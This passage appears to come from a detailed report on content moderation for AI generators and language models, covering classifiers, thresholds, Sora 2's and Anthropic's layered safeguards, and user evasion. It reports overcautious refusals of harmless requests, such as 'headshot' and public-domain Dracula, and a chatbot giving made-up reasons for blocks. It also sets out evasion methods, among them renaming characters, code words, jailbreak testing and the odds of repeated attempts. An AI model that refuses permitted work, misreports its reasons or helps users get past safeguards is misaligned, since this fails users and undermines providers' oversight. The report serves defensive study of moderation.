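The same references appear in material that most people would want to allow. In January 1956, while King was helping to lead a boycott of segregated buses in Montgomery, Alabama, police there arrested him for driving at 30 miles an hour in a 25-mile zone. A teacher who asked for a video of the arrest would want it to show King, a car and the police, which are also the main elements of the mocking video in which he speeds away. A museum's picture of a Nazi rally needs the same flags and uniforms as a picture that glorifies one.

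Satire is often harder to separate from abuse because it relies on disrespect. Meta wrongly banned the Colombian police cartoon, for example. OpenAI defended videos of historical figures by citing "strong free speech interests". King's daughter Bernice replied that many of the videos of her father "never rose to the level of free speech". Her objection is persuasive for a video of King stealing groceries, which makes no point about him or anybody else. But a rule against disrespectful videos of the dead would also block satire of dead dictators.

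The best response to a request can even change over time, so a fixed rule would sometimes be wrong. In October 2025, when videos mocking Martin Luther King Jr. were popular, most requests that combined King with the police may have been malicious. In February, when American schools observe Black History Month, many of the same requests would probably come from students.

A provider that can't judge a user's purpose can still set stricter rules for distributing content than for generating it. OpenAI used stricter thresholds for Sora's public feed, so a teacher could in principle generate a clip for a lesson even if the app wouldn't show it to strangers. But a user who wanted to mock King could generate the same clip and post it on another site.

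## Classifiers and language models as moderators

A description of Pikachu gets past a keyword filter because each word is harmless on its own, but a classifier can score the words together. To build a classifier, developers collect thousands of examples, and people label whether each one breaks the rule. A training program then adjusts the classifier until its scores match the labels as closely as possible.

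Here is a toy classifier for a rule against pictures of Pikachu. It has a weight for each word: +2 for "mouse", +2 for "cheeks", +1 for "yellow", +1 for "cartoon" and −3 for "computer". It adds up the weights of the words in the prompt and subtracts 4, because most prompts have nothing to do with Pikachu. It then converts the total z into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

| Prompt | Total z | Score |
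|---|---|---|
| "a yellow cartoon mouse with red cheeks" | 2 | 0.88 |
| "a yellow cartoon duck" | −2 | 0.12 |
| "a computer mouse with a yellow cable" | −4 | 0.02 |

The company chooses a threshold, say 0.5, and acts on every prompt that scores higher. "Mouse" raises the score, but not enough to get a prompt blocked unless other words raise it too.

Real classifiers use neural networks, which also account for word order and can treat "rodent" much like "mouse". Some handle pictures and sound as well as text. But as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out, a traditional classifier never receives the written rules and has to infer them from what the labelled examples have in common. If the company later gets a licence to put Pikachu on birthday cards, somebody has to relabel the examples and retrain the classifier.

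### Ten million prompts a day

Suppose a generator receives 10 million prompts a day, and one in 1,000 breaks a rule. A classifier catches 95% of the violations and flags 1% of the other prompts:

- violations flagged: 10,000 × 0.95 = 9,500
- innocent prompts flagged: 9,990,000 × 0.01 = 99,900
- share of flags that are correct: 9,500 / 109,400 = 8.7%

If one prompt in ten broke the rules, about 91% of the same classifier's flags would be correct. A seller's claim about how often its flags are correct is therefore of little use to a buyer unless a similar share of the buyer's prompts break the rules.

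Raising the threshold reduces mistaken flags but lets more violations through, and how many more depends on how the scores are spread. In the table, the totals z for innocent and violating prompts are assumed to follow two bell curves of equal width, placed so that one threshold gives the figures above.

| Share of innocent prompts flagged | Violations caught | Violations missed | Innocent prompts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
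|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9,900 | 100 | 499,500 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 500 | 99,900 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | about 8,100 | about 1,900 | 9,990 | 45% |
| 0.01% | about 6,000 | about 4,000 | 999 | 86% |

Each step down the table spares fewer innocent prompts for every extra violation that gets through. Going from 5% to 1% spares about 1,000, going from 1% to 0.1% spares about 65, and going from 0.1% to 0.01% spares about 4.

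The threshold for blocking a prompt depends on how much harm a missed violation does. If it does k times as much harm as a mistaken block, it makes sense to block a prompt when the probability that it breaks the rule is above 1 / (1 + k). For a rule about cartoon characters, k might be 4, so the company would block only prompts that are more than 20% likely to break it. For sexual images of real people, k might be 1,000, and a probability of 0.1% would be enough. This is why one service often has several thresholds. In Sora 2, for example, OpenAI applied stricter thresholds to users who might be under 18 and to videos based on uploads that seemed to show a child.

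### Models that read the rules

A language model can instead receive the written policy along with the item to judge. In October 2025, OpenAI released two such models, gpt-oss-safeguard, which anyone can download and run. They return a verdict and the reasoning behind it. A company that uses them can change its rules by editing the policy, without retraining the model.

The policy has to be clear, much as it would for a new employee. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), written with ROOST, an organisation that builds open-source safety tools, recommends four parts. For the Pikachu rule, they might look like this:

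| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Answer 1 if the prompt breaks this rule and 0 if it does not. |
| Definition | "Pikachu" means the yellow mouse from the Pokémon games, under any name or none. |
| Criteria | Violating: a request for a picture that most fans would recognise as Pikachu. Allowed: other yellow animals, and questions about the games. |
| Examples | "A yellow mouse with red cheeks and a lightning-bolt tail": 1. "A yellow mouse in a chef's hat": 0. |

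The examples should be borderline cases, since the model needs little help with easy ones. The guide advises against words like "generally" and "usually", and suggests a length of 400 to 600 tokens, though the models can handle about 10,000. A company with several policies can put them all in one prompt, though this slightly reduces accuracy.

The guide's sample policy on spam gives each text one label for what it contains and another for what it requests. "Write a sales blast message with 10 links" contains no spam but requests it. Social networks mostly need the content label, while a generator's prompt check also needs the request label.

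In OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), the larger of these two models scored 46.3% on an internal test and the smaller one 43.6%. GPT-5-thinking, a general-purpose model, scored 43.2%, and Safety Reasoner, the internal tool on which OpenAI based the two models, scored 52.2%. An answer counted as correct only if the model judged the text correctly under every one of several policies, so accuracy on each policy could be much higher than these scores. For example, a model that was right 92.6% of the time on each of ten policies would score about 46% if its mistakes were independent. OpenAI doesn't give the actual number of policies.

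The new models had F1 scores of about 79 to 83% on two public sets of labelled text. They scored slightly higher than GPT-5-thinking on one set and slightly lower on the other.

OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than a model working from the policy alone. The choice therefore depends partly on how stable the rule is. A company that has banned spam for ten years probably has enough examples to train a classifier, but it won't have them for a new kind of abuse that appeared this morning.

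The written reasoning helps a company find out why a policy produces odd verdicts, but it is weaker evidence of why a verdict was reached than a blocklist entry. OpenAI warns that the reasoning can include invented content that doesn't reflect the policy, so a plausible explanation may not give the real reason for a verdict.

A good policy also can't supply facts that the text leaves out. *Using LLMs to Moderate Content* (Boicel, 2024) describes informal tests of GPT-4, including one with a quotation from a speech by the civil rights leader Malcolm X that contained a racial slur. The service returned only a warning and did not mention the speaker or the history. Boicel concluded that language models were not ready to moderate commercial services. The tests are old, Boicel admits they were unscientific, and newer models have far more knowledge of context. Still, neither a blocklist nor a model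 can identify who is using a slur from the slur alone. Giving a model the policy also doesn't solve the problem of code words, which got past most of the models in the 2026 algospeak experiments.

Reasoning is also slow and takes a lot of computing power. In some recent launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of OpenAI's total computing. The company often starts with strict policies and relaxes them as it learns how people use the product. For subjects such as self-harm, small classifiers first pick out the relevant conversations, and Safety Reasoner examines only those. OpenAI sometimes lets the user see a result while the slower check is still running. This avoids the delay, but a violation may be visible for a moment.

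### Before generation or after

A provider can use either kind of model on the prompt, the output or both:

| | Prompt check | Output check |
|---|---|---|
| Information | What the user asked for, and sometimes why | What the generator actually made |
| Typical miss | "Videogame, plumber", which produces Mario | An answer in a code that only the prompt explains |
| Cost | Usually small, and a refusal saves the cost of generation | Larger for pictures and video, and the provider has already paid for generation |
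| Delay | Short, and the check can run while generation starts | Added at the end, unless the check runs during generation |

In the example above, the classifier flags 1.1% of prompts. If the provider refuses them all before generating a response, it saves about 1.1% of its generation costs, so a prompt check saves money overall if it costs less than that. But 91% of the saving comes from refusing harmless prompts.

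Output checks on video take a lot of computation. A ten-second clip at 24 frames a second has 240 frames. Checking every twelfth frame reduces this to 20 and still covers anything that stays on screen for at least half a second.

Providers that use two checks also have to decide what happens when they disagree. Suppose each check catches 95% of violations and flags 1% of innocent items, and their mistakes are unrelated. With the same 10 million prompts a day, the results are:

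| Arrangement | Violations stopped | Innocent prompts blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 9,500 | 99,900 | 8.7% |
| Either check can block | 9,975 | 198,801 | 4.8% |
| Both checks must agree | 9,025 | 999 | 90% |

Requiring both checks to agree before blocking removes 99% of the mistaken blocks and misses only 475 more violations. Raising the threshold of a single check until it made equally few mistaken blocks would have missed about 3,500 more. Combining real checks helps less because they tend to make some of the same mistakes. If they always made the same ones, combining them would work exactly as well as using one.

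### Sora 2's layers

OpenAI ran checks before and after Sora 2 generated a video, and either stage could block it. Before generation, classifiers examined the prompt, including any uploaded image. Afterwards, OpenAI checked the frames, a transcript of the audio and a written description of the scene. These later checks included classifiers for child sexual abuse material and a model trained to reason about the content policies.

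To test the system, OpenAI collected thousands of prompts from people who were trying to produce violations. It ran the prompts through a version of Sora 2 without the usual refusals, graded the videos, and then checked how the safeguards handled them:

| Category | Unsafe videos missed | Harmless videos blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content without a real person's likeness | 4.0% | 3.8% |
| Sexual content with a real person's likeness | 1.6% | 2.4% |
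| Self-harm | 0.3% | 5.4% |
| Violence | 4.9% | 3.0% |
| Political persuasion that breaks the rules | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| Extremism and hate | 3.2% | 0.9% |

Self-harm had the lowest rate of missed videos and the highest rate of mistaken blocks. OpenAI may have set a stricter threshold for self-harm because it considered a miss more serious, though harmless videos on the subject may also be harder to recognise.

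These rates don't apply to everyday use. The harmless videos in the test came from prompts meant to cause trouble, so many were probably borderline, while most ordinary videos have nothing to do with self-harm. Applying the 5.4% rate to a service that makes 10 million harmless videos a day would give about 540,000 refusals for self-harm alone, which would be an overestimate. The scores also cover only the checks on the output, so they don't show how many violations the prompt check would have stopped earlier.

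### Anthropic's cascade

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers protect its language model, Claude, against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around its safeguards. They focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic now requires two checks to agree before one of its systems blocks anything.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system that combines written rules with trained classifiers. The rules, called a constitution, list allowed and forbidden content. For example, they allow a recipe for mustard but not one for mustard gas. Claude writes many sample prompts and answers for each kind of content, and the developers train the classifiers on these. Changing the rules still requires retraining, but nobody has to label thousands of new examples by hand.

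Anthropic published an improved system in January 2026. Here are the main results for both:

| | 2025 system | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| Attack tests | 4.4% of 10,000 test jailbreaks succeeded, compared with 86% without the classifiers | One serious weakness found in 198,000 attempts |
| False refusals | 0.38 percentage points more refusals | 0.05% of harmless requests |
| Extra computing | 23.7% | About 1% |

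On a service with 10 million harmless requests a day, the 2025 rate of 0.38% would mean 38,000 false refusals, and the 2026 rate of 0.05% would mean 5,000. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The 2025 figure came from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals, which was not a statistically significant increase. The 2026 figure came from a month of real traffic.

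The attack tests are also hard to compare, because one used automatically generated prompts and the other used people. In a public test of the 2025 system, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to break it. No one got answers to all eight forbidden questions in the first five days, but then four people did. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on a whole range of questions.

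The 2025 system judged prompts and answers separately. Suppose a user tells a text generator to call Pikachu "custard" and then asks for a story about custard. A check that receives only the answer has no way to tell that the story isn't about dessert. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the separate checks with one that reads the answer together with the prompt. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the old design and 2 in 226,000 on the new one. The new rate is less than half the old one, although two cases are too few for a precise comparison.

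Reading everything together made the safeguards about 50% more expensive. To reduce the cost, Cunningham and colleagues put a cheap classifier in front of the expensive one. The cheap classifier examines every conversation and passes on the suspicious ones. The average cost per conversation is then

cost = c + f × C

where c is the cost of the cheap check, C is the cost of the expensive one, and f is the share of conversations that the cheap check passes on. In their intermediate version, c was about a third of C and f was about 10%. If C is 1, the cost is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, and the cheap check accounts for about 77% of it. Making the expensive check more efficient would therefore have saved little more.

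Anthropic then looked for a way to examine every conversation with even less computation. A linear probe uses nearly the same formula as the toy classifier above, but it weighs numbers that Claude computes internally while processing the text instead of words. Claude computes these numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no work. In the final system, a probe screens all the traffic, and another classifier and a probe together evaluate what it flags. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that combining the two kinds of check helps because they tend to detect different things.

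The system also checks the answer while Claude is writing it, so it can stop the answer partway through. But a single odd word can then produce a high score, so during training Cunningham and colleagues averaged the probe's totals over a run of neighbouring tokens. If one token has a total of 8 and the 15 around it each have −2, the single token scores above 0.99, but the average total is about −1.4, which gives a score of 0.2.

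Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak, although experts had found some for the intermediate version. Anthropic ran or organised these tests itself. A more important limitation for image and music generators is that weapons are unusually easy to filter without blocking innocent users, few of whom need detailed instructions for making a nerve agent. A check on hateful memes is unlikely to have so few false refusals, because many innocent users want pictures of police officers, flags or dead politicians.

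### What a fast filter cannot guarantee

A lightweight check uses less computing power than the model it protects, which may limit how reliable it can be. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no prompt filter much faster than the model it guards can be reliable for every possible model.

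The theorem doesn't show how often filters fail with ordinary users. Ball and colleagues built a model for the proof, and they acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived. The prompts in the proof are also carefully engineered, while most people who want a picture of Pikachu just describe one. The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but a filter could still catch 99.9% of everyday violations. It also concerns filters without access to the model's internal workings, so it doesn't apply directly to a probe like Anthropic's.

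Current safeguards are far from providing any such guarantee. Kern (2026) reports in *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* that researchers could still get past OpenAI's and Google's image safeguards in October 2026.

Better methods also don't help if companies don't use them or if their rules allow the content. In *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, Ahmed and Doyle (2026) reran disinformation tests from the spring on six image generators and found real safety improvements at only one company.

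### Which groups the checks wrongly flag

Moderation systems mistakenly flag innocent prompts on some subjects far more often than on others, a difference the base-rate example leaves out. In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025) tested five moderation systems: Perspective, from Google's Jigsaw unit; the moderation services of Google Cloud and OpenAI; Llama Guard, a version of Meta's Llama trained for moderation; and Anthropic's Claude with a moderation prompt.

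The researchers used 543,859 short texts, mostly online comments, and 23,722 longer ones, mostly summaries of films and television episodes. People had already labelled the comments. For the summaries, the researchers used age ratings instead of paying for new labels, since a plot summary should be acceptable for 13-year-olds if the film is.

They then tagged the texts that concerned any of nine groups and calculated, for each group,

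suppression = (share of the group's acceptable texts that the system flags) / (share of all acceptable texts that it flags)

A value of 1 means that the group does no worse than average. Perspective and Google Cloud return scores instead of verdicts, so for them the researchers compared median scores. These are the worst results for each system:

| System | Short texts | Longer texts |
|---|---|---|
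| OpenAI (verdicts) | Non-Christian religions, 2.19 | Men, 5.05 |
| Claude | White people, 1.97 | Men, 2.96 |
| Llama Guard | White people, 2.33 | Non-Christian religions, 2.35 |
| Google Cloud | Non-Christian religions, 1.20 | Non-Christian religions, 3.58 |
| Perspective | LGBT people, 1.58 | Men, 1.22 |

Claude flagged about 25% of the acceptable longer texts about men, compared with about 8% of all acceptable longer texts.

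The choice of texts may explain part of the surprising results for men. Of the 784 longer texts tagged as being about men, 384 came from a collection that OpenAI had made for testing moderation, compared with only 400 of the 3,114 texts about women. The OpenAI texts are probably harder to judge than film summaries.

The finding for non-Christian religions is better supported. Proebsting and colleagues also ran regressions that controlled for length, slurs and the type of text. For OpenAI, Claude and Llama Guard, the odds of a mistaken flag were 3.1 to 5.4 times as high when an acceptable text concerned a non-Christian religion, and 1.3 to 1.6 times as high when it concerned men. These regressions used mostly short texts, so they are weaker evidence about stories.

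The systems tended to flag text about disability as self-harm, text about non-Christian religions as hate, and text about both gay and straight people as sexual content. These associations probably come from the training examples. If the word "gay" appears mostly in insults there, a classifier may learn to treat the word itself as a warning sign and flag a harmless sentence like "I'm gay".

One set of test texts isolates this effect by putting different identity terms into the same short phrases. OpenAI had trained its classifier on similar phrases, and its suppression values were at or near zero for seven of the nine groups. The other two values were 3.59 for LGBT people and 1.83 for straight people, so the training helped with most terms but not with those for sexual orientation.

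Violence caused many of the other mistakes. The researchers read 50 wrongly flagged or high-scoring longer texts for each system, and violence was the most common theme for every system except Llama Guard. It appeared in 32 of the 50 texts for Claude and 29 for OpenAI, often because a television plot included a shooting. A writer who asks for an ordinary crime story could run into the same problem. For Llama Guard, 34 of the 50 texts fit none of the researchers' categories, and many seemed entirely harmless.

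A high score from Google Cloud isn't necessarily a mistake. The service also scores texts for subjects such as "Religion & Belief", and the researchers used each text's highest score in any category, so a story about a mosque should score highly. The study also included only acceptable texts, so a system that misses many violations could still do well.

Still, Perspective's values were mostly close to 1, and Jigsaw has worked on this problem for years. Jigsaw's results suggest that developers can reduce these differences between groups, at least for the kinds of text they test.

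## What users do when a filter blocks them

When a filter blocks a request, rightly or wrongly, the user can give up, resend it, reword it, or ask other people what works. Suppose a user asks an image generator for Dracula eating an ice cream and gets a refusal with no explanation. The user guesses that the name is the problem and asks for a pale count in a black cape. If that works, the user may post the wording on a forum, where others can copy it. If it doesn't, the user guesses again. Once the provider notices and blocks the new wording, people look for another.

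*User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (Shen, Bhatta et al., 2025) examines 254 comments on 41 Sora videos. Some commenters complained that the moderation was inconsistent or opaque, and others shared ways to reword blocked prompts. Many also discouraged people from misusing images of real people. The study selected videos with at least ten comments and left out very short ones, so it doesn't show how common any of this was.

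Many people resubmit the same prompt without rewording it. *Un-Straightening Generative AI* (2025), a study of queer artists who used DALL·E 3, describes a participant who asked for a Gustave Moreau painting of Oedipus and the Sphinx three times because the system rejected the first two attempts. The artists made 1,499 attempts with 325 prompts, an average of between four and five per prompt. Some of those repeats must have come from people who got a picture and wanted another version, so the figure overstates how often they retried after a refusal.

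People also reword prompts when nothing has been blocked. Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (*The Garden of Forking Prompts*, 2026) studied 275,635 story requests in public logs of ChatGPT conversations. They found 24,291 groups of prompts, each of which grew out of a single original. Users most often edited the original to change the plot.

Some of these edits may still have been attempts to get past a refusal, since 43.5% of the story prompts were explicit. About 94% of the edited prompts were reworked from a prompt in a different conversation, so a check that reads only the current conversation would usually miss the earlier version.

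### The chance of at least one success

If each attempt has a probability p of getting through, the probability of at least one success in n attempts follows the same formula as the chance that a long text contains a blocked word:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 5% and n = 20, this is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

| Chance per attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |
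| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 20% | 67% | 99% | nearly 100% |

A check that stops 95% of violating prompts would still let nearly two in three users get at least one through if they each tried 20 times. To reduce that share to 5%, the check would have to stop about 99.7% of attempts.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but in practice they aren't. A keyword filter gives the same verdict on the same text every time, so sending one blocked prompt 20 times amounts to a single attempt. When a system involves some randomness, attempts are partly independent. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), a test of how well AI tools help to design interactive stories, reports refusals of several harmless prompts. Some went through on a second try, but Claude Fable 5 kept mistaking four of the prompts for dangerous cybersecurity content when the testers repeated them.

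The formula overstates how often users get past the filter, because some requests are harder to get through than others. Suppose half of all forbidden requests have a 10% chance per attempt and the other half have no chance at all. The average is still 5%, but only 44% of users have succeeded after 20 attempts, compared with 64% if every request had a 5% chance. Any spread around the same average lowers the success rate, because a request that has already failed a few times is more likely to be one of the hard ones.

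Learning from failed attempts raises a user's chance of getting past the filter. If the chance starts at 5% and rises by one percentage point after each failure, the user has a 96% chance of succeeding within 20 attempts.

Sharing matters even more, because n then includes everyone's attempts. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of getting past a check and 1,000 people try twice each, the probability that at least one person gets through is 86%. If that person posts the wording and it works reliably, everyone else can succeed on the first try until the provider fixes the gap. In practice, people get bored, run out of free attempts or lose their accounts, so few make close to 100 attempts.

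### Seventeen tags on Instagram

The best-known study of this kind of adaptation is about Instagram. In 2012, the company restricted tags that people used to promote eating disorders. Users could still add the banned tags to their posts, but searches for them returned nothing. For other tags, Instagram kept the search results and added a warning with links to sources of help.

In a 2016 study, Stevie Chancellor and colleagues at Georgia Tech examined 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 and found 672 variants of the 17 moderated tags, or about 40 per tag. One tag had 107. Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* quotes Chancellor as saying that people "pretty much stopped using the banned terms" but stayed in touch through the new ones. Posts with the variants received 15 to 30% more likes and comments than posts with the original tags. Self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts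 also came up more often in these posts than in posts from the wider community.

The full headline of the university's announcement includes the claim that banning words "Makes It Worse". The evidence for that claim is weaker than the evidence that people switched tags. A few of the variants may have been typing errors, but it is hard to think of a reason other than the ban for people to abandon 17 tags and take up hundreds of near copies.

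The higher engagement could come from a change in who was posting. Suppose a tag starts with 800 posts from casual users, which get 10 likes each, and 200 from committed users, which get 14. The average is 10.8. After the restriction, the casual users stop using the tag and the committed ones move to a variant, where the average is 14. Engagement per post is now 30% higher, although no post gets more likes than before and the total has fallen from 10,800 likes to 2,800. The same process would make the posts on the variants look darker, because the people who learn a new tag are probably the most deeply involved.

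Munmun De Choudhury, one of the researchers, offers a different explanation. Before the ban, a search found one tag, and afterwards it found dozens of similar ones, which gave people more to look at. She may well be right, but Instagram was also growing fast in those years, so later posts had a larger potential audience. To separate these causes, researchers would need to follow the same people before and after the restriction and compare them with a similar community whose tags Instagram had left alone. The figures also provide little information about the people a search ban is most likely to help, those who never found the community because the obvious search no longer worked.

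Chancellor proposed leaving the tags searchable but putting links to help on the results page and having the search box suggest terms related to recovery.

### When Reddit closed whole forums

Reddit consists of forums called subreddits, which users create and moderate themselves. In 2015, the company closed several for harassment, including one for ridiculing fat people, which had more than 150,000 subscribers, and a racist one with more than 20,000. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017) studied what members of the closed subreddits did next.

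They paired each member with a similar Reddit user who had posted in related forums but not in the closed ones, matching them on the age of the account, its popularity score and its number of posts. They then estimated the effect of the ban as

effect = (members after − members before) − (comparison users after − comparison users before)

The second bracket removes changes that affected everybody, such as a general fall in activity on Reddit that summer. To measure hateful language, the researchers used a program to pick the 100 words most typical of each forum, then checked by hand which ones people mostly used in hate speech.

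| | Forum ridiculing fat people | Racist forum |
|---|---|---|
| Members studied | 22,211 | 3,347 |
| Went inactive (members / comparison users) | 21% / 10% | 19% / 16% |
| Deleted their accounts (members / comparison users) | 12% / 11% | 21% / 13% |
| Change in hate words, hand-checked list | −91% | −81% |
| Change in typical words, automatic list | −82% | −59% |

The last two rows show how much the gap between members and comparison users shrank. Members of the racist forum had used about 40 more of the hand-checked words per 10,000 than comparison users, and this difference fell to about 8. Members who stayed on Reddit kept posting about as much as the comparison users, so the drop wasn't simply due to them posting less.

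Hateful language also didn't seem to move to other parts of the site. Members of one closed forum became at least twice as active in 1,201 other subreddits, and members of the other did so in 275, but neither the newcomers nor the existing members used significantly more hateful language there.

The members probably did discuss the subject less after the ban. The study measured hate speech with word lists drawn from posts made before the ban, so a switch to new code words, like the Instagram users', would have counted as an improvement. But the automatic lists also contained ordinary words such as "BMI" and "welfare", which nobody had a reason to disguise, and use of the words on those lists fell steeply too.

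The results outside Reddit were less encouraging. Chandrasekharan and colleagues found 1,536 of the larger forum's usernames on Voat, a rival site where replacements for both forums carried on as before. They concede that Reddit had made these users "someone else's problem" and that the internet as a whole was probably no less hateful.

A forum is much harder to replace than a word. Anyone who sees a misspelled tag can guess what it means, and the person who posts it keeps the same account and followers. A replacement forum has to gather members and moderators again, and it starts without the old posts or a location people already know. If 15,000 of 150,000 subscribers move to the replacement, it has 10% of the members but only about 1% of the pairs of people who could talk to each other. On Reddit, members opened copies within days, but the company closed them or they died out within weeks,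 before they could grow. The established forums that remained had their own rules and moderators, and some reportedly feared that they would be next.

A later and larger round of closures had a smaller effect. In *The Great Ban*, Cima, Avvenuti and colleagues (2024) examined 16 million comments by about 17,000 users after Reddit closed nearly 2,000 communities. They found that 15.6% of the users left and that the rest became 6.6% less toxic on average, while 5% became far more toxic. *Investigating the heterogenous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (2024) puts the average reduction at 4.1%. Toxicity scores cover general rudeness as well as slurs, so these percentages aren't directly comparable with those from 2015. Still, they suggest that the effects of closing two notorious forums don't reliably predict the effects of closing nearly 2,000.

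The provider of a generator can ban words, but it mostly has no gathering places to ban, because its users work alone and, when they do meet to compare prompts, often use another company's site. We therefore expect blocked prompts to produce something closer to the Instagram result than to the Reddit one.

### What users of generators say about refusals

Gao and colleagues studied both sides of a refusal: what the services promise and what users say happens. They collected the policies of 14 text and image generators in late 2024:

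| What the policies contain | Services (out of 14) |
|---|---|
| A ban on getting around restrictions | 14 |
| Specific rules about output | 13 |
| Specific rules about prompts | 10 |
| A mention of automated detection | 7 |
| A mention of human review | 5 |
| A clear way to appeal, other than legal action | 5 |

Most of the appeals were for suspended accounts, so a user usually could not appeal a single blocked picture. DreamStudio, an image service, told users unhappy with a blurred result that they could "always try again with a different prompt". All 14 services banned evasion, but at least one also recommended rewording, and an ordinary user may find it hard to tell the two apart.

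To study users' experiences, the researchers searched seven subreddits for words such as "censor", "filter" and "refuse". They found 1,123 relevant posts and analysed 130 of them, with 3,839 comments. The posts contained examples of all six services in the study successfully blocking requests, including requests for pornography, scams and hate speech. Some users were glad of the blocks, including one who was relieved that tools for making fake sexual pictures hadn't existed in their teens.

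Users of five of the six services reported blocks on harmless requests. One said that DALL·E had rejected the word "headshot" in a request for a portrait, presumably because it can also mean a shot to the head. Users of five services also described inconsistent decisions. For example, a request for Batman and Catwoman getting married was blocked, but one for the less famous superheroes Nightwing and Starfire was allowed. On all six services, people writing fiction or making art felt that the rules didn't take into account what they were making.

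Users of five services also complained about how blocks were explained. One asked ChatGPT for pencil sketches of foxes, and the filter blocked one of the four pictures. When the user asked why, ChatGPT replied that it didn't know. In other cases the model gave a reason that made no sense. The filter may be a separate program that doesn't pass its reasons to the model, so the model can easily make one up.

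Users who aren't told why a filter blocked them experiment with different wording. One user complained of having to "redo a message 10 times" to find the words that triggered the filter. That user was trying to get work done, but someone trying to evade the filter would use the same method. Others gave up on the service or waited a long time for help. One needed five months to recover an account after what they called innocent mistakes.

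These accounts can't show how often the services were wrong. The search terms favoured complaints, people rarely post about a refusal they think they deserved, and the researchers couldn't check whether each request was as harmless as its author said. The posts also date from 2024 or earlier.

### The backlash against Sora 2's new rules

A stricter filter can quickly turn ordinary users against it, as happened when OpenAI reversed its policy on copyrighted characters in October 2025. Users noticed the change on the Saturday after Sora 2 launched. Almost 300 people replied to one Reddit thread about it, according to 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails*, and one angrily estimated that Sora was now flagging 90% of their requests. Some of the blocks were clearly too broad. When the journalist asked for Dracula hanging out in Paris, Sora refused and cited similarity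 to third-party content, although the character comes from Bram Stoker's 1897 novel and is in the public domain.

Sora also refused Winnie the Pooh and Steamboat Willie, the first version of Mickey Mouse released in cinemas. These requests are harder to filter correctly. The early versions of both characters are free to use in the United States, but Disney still owns later ones, and a generator trained on pictures of all of them may draw a version that Disney owns.

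Users also complained inside the app. Popular videos showed Martin Luther King Jr. dreaming that Sora would stop being so strict, and the television painter Bob Ross finding a copyright violation on his canvas. Tangermann reports in *OpenAI's Sora Is in Serious Trouble* that the app had a 2.9-star rating on Apple's App Store little more than a week after launch.

Users found workarounds just as fast. Creative Bloq's *Did OpenAI really not see the Sora 2 copyright controversy coming* reports that they were already changing characters' names or uploading unofficial pictures of them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had warned that some videos would get through that shouldn't. Most of the reported successes involved characters OpenAI now meant to block, so these users were breaking the rules. But OpenAI had allowed the same requests a few days earlier, and many of these users probably thought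 of themselves as fans rather than evaders. The filter also refused users who only wanted Dracula, and they could read the same tips.

Rewording after a refusal is therefore weak evidence of bad intent. The 99% accurate check described earlier blocks 990 requests that break a rule and 9,990 that don't. Even if 60% of the rule-breakers reword their requests and only 30% of the innocent users do, 594 rule-breakers and 2,997 innocent users will reword, so 83% of those who reword weren't asking for anything forbidden.

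## What trust and safety teams do about evasion

Trust and safety teams write and enforce a service's rules. They can't punish everyone who rewords a blocked prompt, because most of those users may be innocent, but they can't leave a check unchanged once people have found a way around it. Many of their methods come from fighting spam and fraud on social networks, and some have to be adapted for AI generators.

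### The cycle of attack and response

A clear account of the problem dates from 2011, when Stein, Chen and Mangla, in *Facebook Immune System*, described the software that protected Facebook from spam and phishing, which means tricking people into giving away their passwords. The software made 25 billion checks a day. Stein and colleagues divide an attack into four phases:

1. Attack: Facebook hasn't noticed the messages yet, so they spread freely.
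2. Detect: Facebook has noticed but is still preparing a response, for example by training a classifier.
3. Defence: the response works, and the attackers haven't realised it yet.
4. Mutate: the attackers have realised it and are looking for a way around it.

The attackers control the first two phases and Facebook controls the last two. Facebook therefore tries to shorten the first two and lengthen the last two, until attacking costs more than it earns.

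In one case, phishers sent messages with predictable subject lines, which Facebook could easily filter. The phishers then added punctuation and images to disguise the text. Facebook responded by using spam reports from users and the senders' IP addresses. Adding punctuation was easy, but to change their IP addresses, the phishers had to send their messages through networks of hijacked computers.

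Speed can matter more than accuracy. If an attack affects 1,000 users today and will affect 100,000 tomorrow, Stein and colleagues would rather have a classifier today that wrongly flags 2% of innocent items than wait a day for one that wrongly flags 1%.

The same reasoning applies to generators, although a generator's provider can't expect many user reports, whereas Facebook could rely on them from people who received spam. The provider can still see all its traffic, so it can notice when 500 accounts start using the same odd phrase on the same day.

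An evader can reword a prompt and still get the picture they want, but can't change the picture much without losing what they were after. This is a good reason for providers to spend money on checking outputs.

### Rules about harms, and checks at several speeds

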